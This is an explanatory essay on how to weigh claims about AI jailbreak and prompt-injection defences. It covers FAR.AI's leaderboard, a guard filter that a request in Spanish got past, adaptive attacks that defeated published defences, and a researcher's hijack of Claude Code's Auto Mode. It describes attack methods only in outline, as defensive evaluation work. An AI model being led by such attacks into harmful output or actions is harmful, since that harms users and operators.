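FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested four companies' whole AI models, with all their safeguards switched on, using the same attacks under the same conditions. It announced the results on 29 July 2026 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Companies usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their previous model, so customers can't tell from these comparisons whether a rival's are better.

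In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) randomly assembled 1,000 attacks from a pool of known techniques, and experts assembled 500 more from the same pool. The researchers called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They also estimated the average amount an attacker using their tools would spend to find one universal attack by random search. The results are for the week of 13 July.

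| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The differences between the two pairs of models are far too large to be due to chance. Although the counts for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were zero, up to 0.3% of random attacks from this pool could still be universal against either model, by the rule of three. FAR.AI describes the leaderboard as a minimum standard and doesn't certify any model as secure.

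Expert attacks were universal far more often than random ones. For Grok 4.5, 77% of expert attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The experts hadn't tailored their attacks to a particular model, so Timm and colleagues expect that tailoring them would produce even more universal attacks.

The ranking measures only resistance to attack. A model that refused every request would share first place, so an operator would also need to know how often each model refuses harmless questions. The results can't show how much of a model's resistance comes from its own training and how much comes from its company's filters.

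FAR.AI chose the attacks and wrote the standard, but it isn't one of the companies whose models it ranked. It shared full transcripts privately with the companies whose models failed. Results like these also go out of date quickly. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal expert attacks in biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four areas stayed about the same or rose.

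### Why fixed test sets are not enough

A fixed test set, whether public or secret, contains only the attacks that its author thought of. Public attacks also go out of date. Timm and colleagues reworked known techniques because they expected companies to have blocked the widely shared originals.

Donn Felker's *I Built a Prompt Injection Guard in 48 Hours* shows how large the gap can be between a filter's results on its maker's tests and its results on other inputs. Felker built his filter at a company hackathon in 2026. He started with an open model for detecting injections, which missed all his examples of data theft, and trained it further on a dataset he had written. After several rounds, it had an F1 of about 0.97 on his own tests, and for a few hours he believed he had solved the problem. Then the filter let through a request he wrote in Spanish.

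His score may have been correct for the tests he used. But he wrote both the training examples and the tests, so they could have the same gap. A stranger who spoke another language might have found it in minutes.

Felker concludes that nobody can solve prompt injection with a classifier, at least for now, because a request can be expressed in unlimited ways. One failure in Spanish is weak evidence for that. Bassani and Sanchez translated about 31,000 prompts into four languages, and the scores of some harmful-content filters fell much less than others. From English to Spanish, ToxiGen HateBERT's F1 score fell from 0.651 to 0.050, while Llama Guard Defensive's fell only from 0.850 to 0.832. A developer can therefore reduce a filter's weakness in one language.

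The stronger argument is that an attacker can keep looking for the next weakness. Felker cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which adaptive attacks got past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% for most. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) found that adding a single token fooled the filters they tested 44.5% of the time on average.

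If nearly every filter eventually fails, testers need to report how much work each one took to break. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute in which every leading model proved vulnerable. The time needed to jailbreak them varied enormously, and for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. A report that recorded only success or failure would not have shown that improvement.

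An adaptive test comparing two filters should give each one the same testers, hours and number of attempts. Half the testers should start with one filter and half with the other, since they will get better with practice. The thresholds must stay at the matched false positive rates. Testers also need comparable access to both filters, since they can read FIE's code but may see only a commercial system's verdicts. The team can either limit testers to verdicts, which compares the filters' detection, or allow them everything a real attacker could obtain, which compares the products under realistic conditions.

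The testers then report the time to the first success and the share of harmful goals they achieved within the limit. They keep the attacks private, but should tell the filter's maker about them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. A small team should therefore agree with the maker on a contact and on permission to test before it starts. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which needs such arrangements for its own work.

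## Deciding how much a post's result counts as evidence

Most readers see a claim about a safety filter before anyone has replicated it, so they have to decide how much weight to give the developer's own result. A post is evidence for its claim only if the post would be more likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. Kaur used the same comparison to work out how much one reproduced jailbreak should change a reader's mind.

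### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer claims that a new filter catches more fresh attacks than a named commercial system at the same false positive rate. Before reading the post, a reader thinks 5% of such claims are true. Statisticians call this starting estimate the prior. The reader also guesses that 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones would lead to a favourable post. The figure for false claims is high because weak baselines, leaked test prompts and lucky choices can all produce a good score even when the filter is no better.

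An outside team then tests the filter. The reader thinks the team would confirm a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. Out of 2,000 such claims, these would remain after each step:

| | True claims | False claims | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| With a favourable post | 90 | 1,140 | 7% |
| Also confirmed independently | 72 | 57 | 56% |

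The post multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5 (90 / 60), and the outside team's confirmation multiplies them by 16 (80 / 5). If the team had failed to confirm the claim, the probability would have dropped to 1.6%. A second confirmation would raise the probability from 56% to about 95%, provided the two tests didn't share a flaw, such as the same mislabelled prompts.

All four inputs are guesses, and a different prior changes the results. With a prior of 20%, the probability would be 27% after the post and 86% after the confirmation. With either prior, the confirmation raises the probability far more than the post does.

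Selective posting makes a result weaker evidence, even if every number in it is correct. Suppose a better filter wins 90% of tests, and one that is no better wins 25% through luck or the developer's choices. If the developer commits to a single test, a win is 3.6 times as likely with the better filter. If the developer instead runs three independent tests and posts any win, the better filter almost always leads to a post and the other one does 58% of the time, so a posted win is only 1.7 times as likely with the better filter.

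### Disclosures that make a post stronger evidence

A developer can strengthen a post by publishing material that would be hard to produce if the claim were false:

- Code lets other people repeat the test, so a developer who posts invented or miscounted scores risks exposure.
- Item-level outputs, meaning each filter's score and verdict for every prompt, let readers correct wrong labels and compare the filters at matched false positive rates.
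- Failures, including tests the filter lost, are a sign that the developer didn't post only the wins.
- Fresh data, collected after the developer has finished the filter, guards against leaked prompts and lucky versions.

Fresh data probably helps most, because it can expose mistakes the developer doesn't know about. Singh had published his test script by May, but running it would not have revealed the leak in his training data.

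Suppose these disclosures together cut the chance that a false claim produces a favourable post from 60% to 10%, while the chance for a true claim stayed at 90%. The post would then raise the probability that the claim is true from 5% to 32%. A link to code that nobody has run should raise it less, because such a link mainly deters cheating.

Admissions of failure also vary in value. In May, Singh admitted that his false positive rate was higher than Meta's, but he presented it as a worthwhile tradeoff. His later package page, *Failure Intelligence Engine (FIE)*, reports results that are more damaging to his product, and developers have little reason to invent such results. It reports that harmful requests phrased without obvious trigger words get past FIE about half the time. It also gives gpt-oss-safeguard an average recall of 94%, compared with 85.8% for FIE, and describes FIE's advantage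 as easy deployment rather than better detection.

### A scale from headline to reliable result

The grades below apply to a single claim, so one post can contain claims at several grades.

| Grade | What is available | What a reader may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare headline | a score or ranking without enough detail to repeat the test | note it as a lead |
| 2. Described test | versions, data, counts and test code | try the filter |
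| 3. Open test | also item-level outputs, failures, a search for leaked prompts and results on fresh data | cite the result with its limits |
| 4. One independent test | results from an outside team that chose its own prompts and matched the false positive rates | cite it as confirmed for that version and task, and rely on it where mistakes are cheap |
| 5. Repeated independent tests | agreement between several teams using different prompts, including adaptive attacks | rely on it for the versions and uses tested |

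A higher grade means better evidence, either for or against the claim. If three independent teams find that a filter loses to its baseline, a reader can rely on that result.

An unlikely claim can still justify a trial. If a better filter would save an operator 50 hours of work, a 7% chance of finding one justifies spending about three and a half hours on a trial. Replacing a working filter on the same evidence would be reckless. During the trial, the new filter should run alongside the old one and record its verdicts without blocking anyone.

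Trying a filter also means running a stranger's code. PyPI warns that it doesn't audit packages, and FIE's files have no provenance record showing where the developer built them. An isolated computer without passwords or customer data is the safest place for a first trial.

Singh's claim that FIE beats Prompt Guard was at grade 2 in May. He had published the test script and enough figures for readers to recover the counts, but he reported only totals for each filter and no search for leaked prompts. After the audit, the claim was still at grade 2 but less likely to be true, because leaked prompts might explain part of the high recall.

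The later package page adds a comparison in which the retrained FIE far outperforms "offline injection/jailbreak baselines" whose recall is about 22% to 26%. The page doesn't name those baselines or give their false positive rates, so a reader should treat the comparison as a lead. Singh's findings about FIE's own weaknesses come close to grade 3. He published the audit script and the unfavorable results, so readers can cite those findings along with their limits.

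### Arguments for and against heeding individual posts

The main argument against individual posts is that they take little effort to produce and unfavourable results tend to stay private. A developer can test a filter in an afternoon and not publish the result if the filter does worse than the commercial systems.

Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* makes a similar argument about companies, which often advertise that their filters detect attacks with 95% to 98% accuracy or more. Mindgard compares their methods to "marking your own homework". Many vendors test on public collections of obvious attacks. Mindgard suspects that even vendors that don't train on an independent benchmark make sure their products do well on it. Customers who want to run their own tests often lack the expertise and ask the vendor how to do it.

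The complaint is plausible, and FIE's high score on leaked prompts shows how misleading a familiar benchmark can be. But Mindgard sells security testing and advises buyers to hire outside testers. Its evidence comes from its own customers, some of whom reported large gaps between advertised and actual detection. It also says it has yet to see a filter that its adaptive attacks can't bypass. Mindgard names no vendors and gives no counts, so its claim is at grade 1. A bypass also doesn't refute an accuracy figure, because a filter could catch 97% of common attacks and still fail against someone who keeps trying.

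Mindgard also compares the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company deliberately programmed cars to behave differently during official tests. Mindgard offers no evidence that filter makers do anything similar.

However, individuals do find real faults in large companies' products. The software developer Simon Willison describes one example in *The Summer of Johann* (2025). In August 2025, the independent researcher Johann Rehberger published a report every day on security problems in AI tools. By the middle of the month he had covered ten tools, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules. Willison called the series a "fantastic and horrifying demonstration" of how widespread the problems were.

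A record like this should raise the prior. Willison (2026) counts Rehberger among the most credible researchers on prompt injection. If half of a researcher's claims of a given kind turn out to be true, a post that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises the probability that a new claim is true from 50% to 60%. For the claimant in the earlier example, the probability after such a post was 7%. Newcomers have no such record, so they need to disclose more.

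Open code also makes an individual's claim faster to check than a claim about a closed product. Singh invites readers to run his leak search on their own data and to send him prompts that get past FIE. Someone testing a hosted service needs an account and possibly permission.

Requiring every result to have a university or company behind it would also protect established companies, which can pay for studies of their own products. The outsiders most likely to challenge them often can't afford such studies, so readers would dismiss even reproducible faults because an outsider found them.

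Individual posts therefore deserve more weight when they report a fault than when they announce a win. Other people can check a reproducible fault quickly, while a win depends on many choices that leave developers room to mislead themselves. Rehberger's record is good evidence that individuals can find faults, but it doesn't make Singh's comparison more reliable.

Readers' comments don't reliably correct mistakes. In a comment on Singh's May post, Truong Bui singled out the drop in false positives from 34% to 8% "just from adding the PAIR classifier". The comment repeats Singh's explanation, which his own ablation study contradicts.

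### The same standard for companies

A company's self-reported result needs the same disclosures as an individual's. VentureBeat compared what three companies had published about attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Anthropic gave attack success rates from 0% to 78.6%, depending on how its model was used, and showed how the rates changed over 1 to 200 attempts. OpenAI published only benchmark scores, and Google only relative improvements. Anthropic's 0% is more credible because it also published the 78.6%, which a company reporting only its good results would have left out.

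Even an outside test can make a system look safer than it is if it covers only some attacks. Auto Mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, replaces the user's approval of each action with an automatic check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a test commissioned by the company found a 0.00% attack success rate for Auto Mode with Claude Opus 5. But *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by Rehberger writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), later reported rates of 60% to 80% on a small sample.

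Both results can be correct. The commissioned test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks that the testers had developed against an older model and kept from Anthropic. Rehberger designed his attack for the system he was testing. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he ran three variants five times each and called the results "not comprehensive". Four successes in five runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 38% to 96%, which is too wide for a useful estimate, though even its lower end is far from zero. The two rates may not measure the same kind of attack, since Willison accepted a reader's objection that Rehberger's wasn't a classic prompt injection.

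### The legal standard for advertised performance

US advertising law requires companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims before they make them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, considers claims without one unfair and deceptive. If an advertisement uses a phrase such as "tests prove", the FTC expects the company to have at least the level of support it claims to have.

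In April 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which advertised its detector for AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. CyberScoop reports that, according to the complaint, Workado took the underlying model from Hugging Face and didn't build or train it. The model had been trained on academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing text. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the complaint as alleging that Workado hadn't tested the detector's performance itself.

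The 53% figure needs as much care as the 98% figure. An FTC official said the detector "did no better than a coin toss", but the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) applies the figure to AI-written text outside academia, so it is a recall, the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags. A coin toss would also flag half of all human-written texts, and neither the announcement nor the analysis gives the detector's false positive rate. If the detector never flagged a human-written text, it would be 76.5% accurate on an even mix of human and AI texts, which is much better than a coin toss but still far below 98%.

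The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The FTC explains that Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims aren't misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. The company must keep that evidence. According to the FTC's analysis of the proposed order, the evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness", and Workado must post a description of it within a day of making a claim. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

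In the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so the settlement doesn't establish that they were true. The order binds only Workado and doesn't determine how the FTC would treat an individual's post about free software.

Unlike the probability test, the FTC's legal test is based on the evidence a company had when it made the claim, so a company can break the rule with a claim that later turns out to be true. A reader deciding whether to use a filter can also consider evidence that appeared afterwards, such as Singh's audit. The law also doesn't specify how good a test must be. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), notes that standards of evidence for AI performance are still developing and will probably require information about a model's testing and training.

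### How to cite an unreplicated result

A careful writer names who measured a result and any condition it depends on. The Decoder does both when it reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Claude Opus 5. It attributes the figure to the system card, Anthropic's own report on the model, and adds that the result holds only with Auto Mode switched on. A writer could also state the uncertainty. By the rule of three, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios are consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

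"Reports" is a better verb than "shows" or "proves" for an unreplicated result. "Claims" can suggest disbelief, so a writer who uses it for a student's result should use it for Meta's too.

A writer who mentions a result only as a lead could write:

Ayush Singh reports that his filter, FIE, caught more jailbreak prompts than Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 in a test he ran himself. We have not checked the result.

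A fuller citation includes the counts and any problem that came to light later:

In its developer's own test, FIE v1.2 flagged 278 of 282 jailbreak prompts and 8 of 100 harmless ones. Llama Prompt Guard 2-86M flagged 183 of the jailbreak prompts and none of the harmless ones. The developer later found that 52.5% of JailbreakBench, the source of the jailbreak prompts, had leaked into FIE's training data. We know of no independent replication as of [date].

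For a company's result on private data, the wording could be:

Meta reports that Llama Prompt Guard 2-86M catches 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate on its own English test. Outsiders can't recompute the figure because Meta has not published the test data.

For a jailbreak with few attempts, the writer should give the count instead of a percentage:

> [Name] reports that the attack succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts against [model, version and settings] on [date]. We know of no independent replication, and five attempts are too few to estimate how often the attack would succeed.
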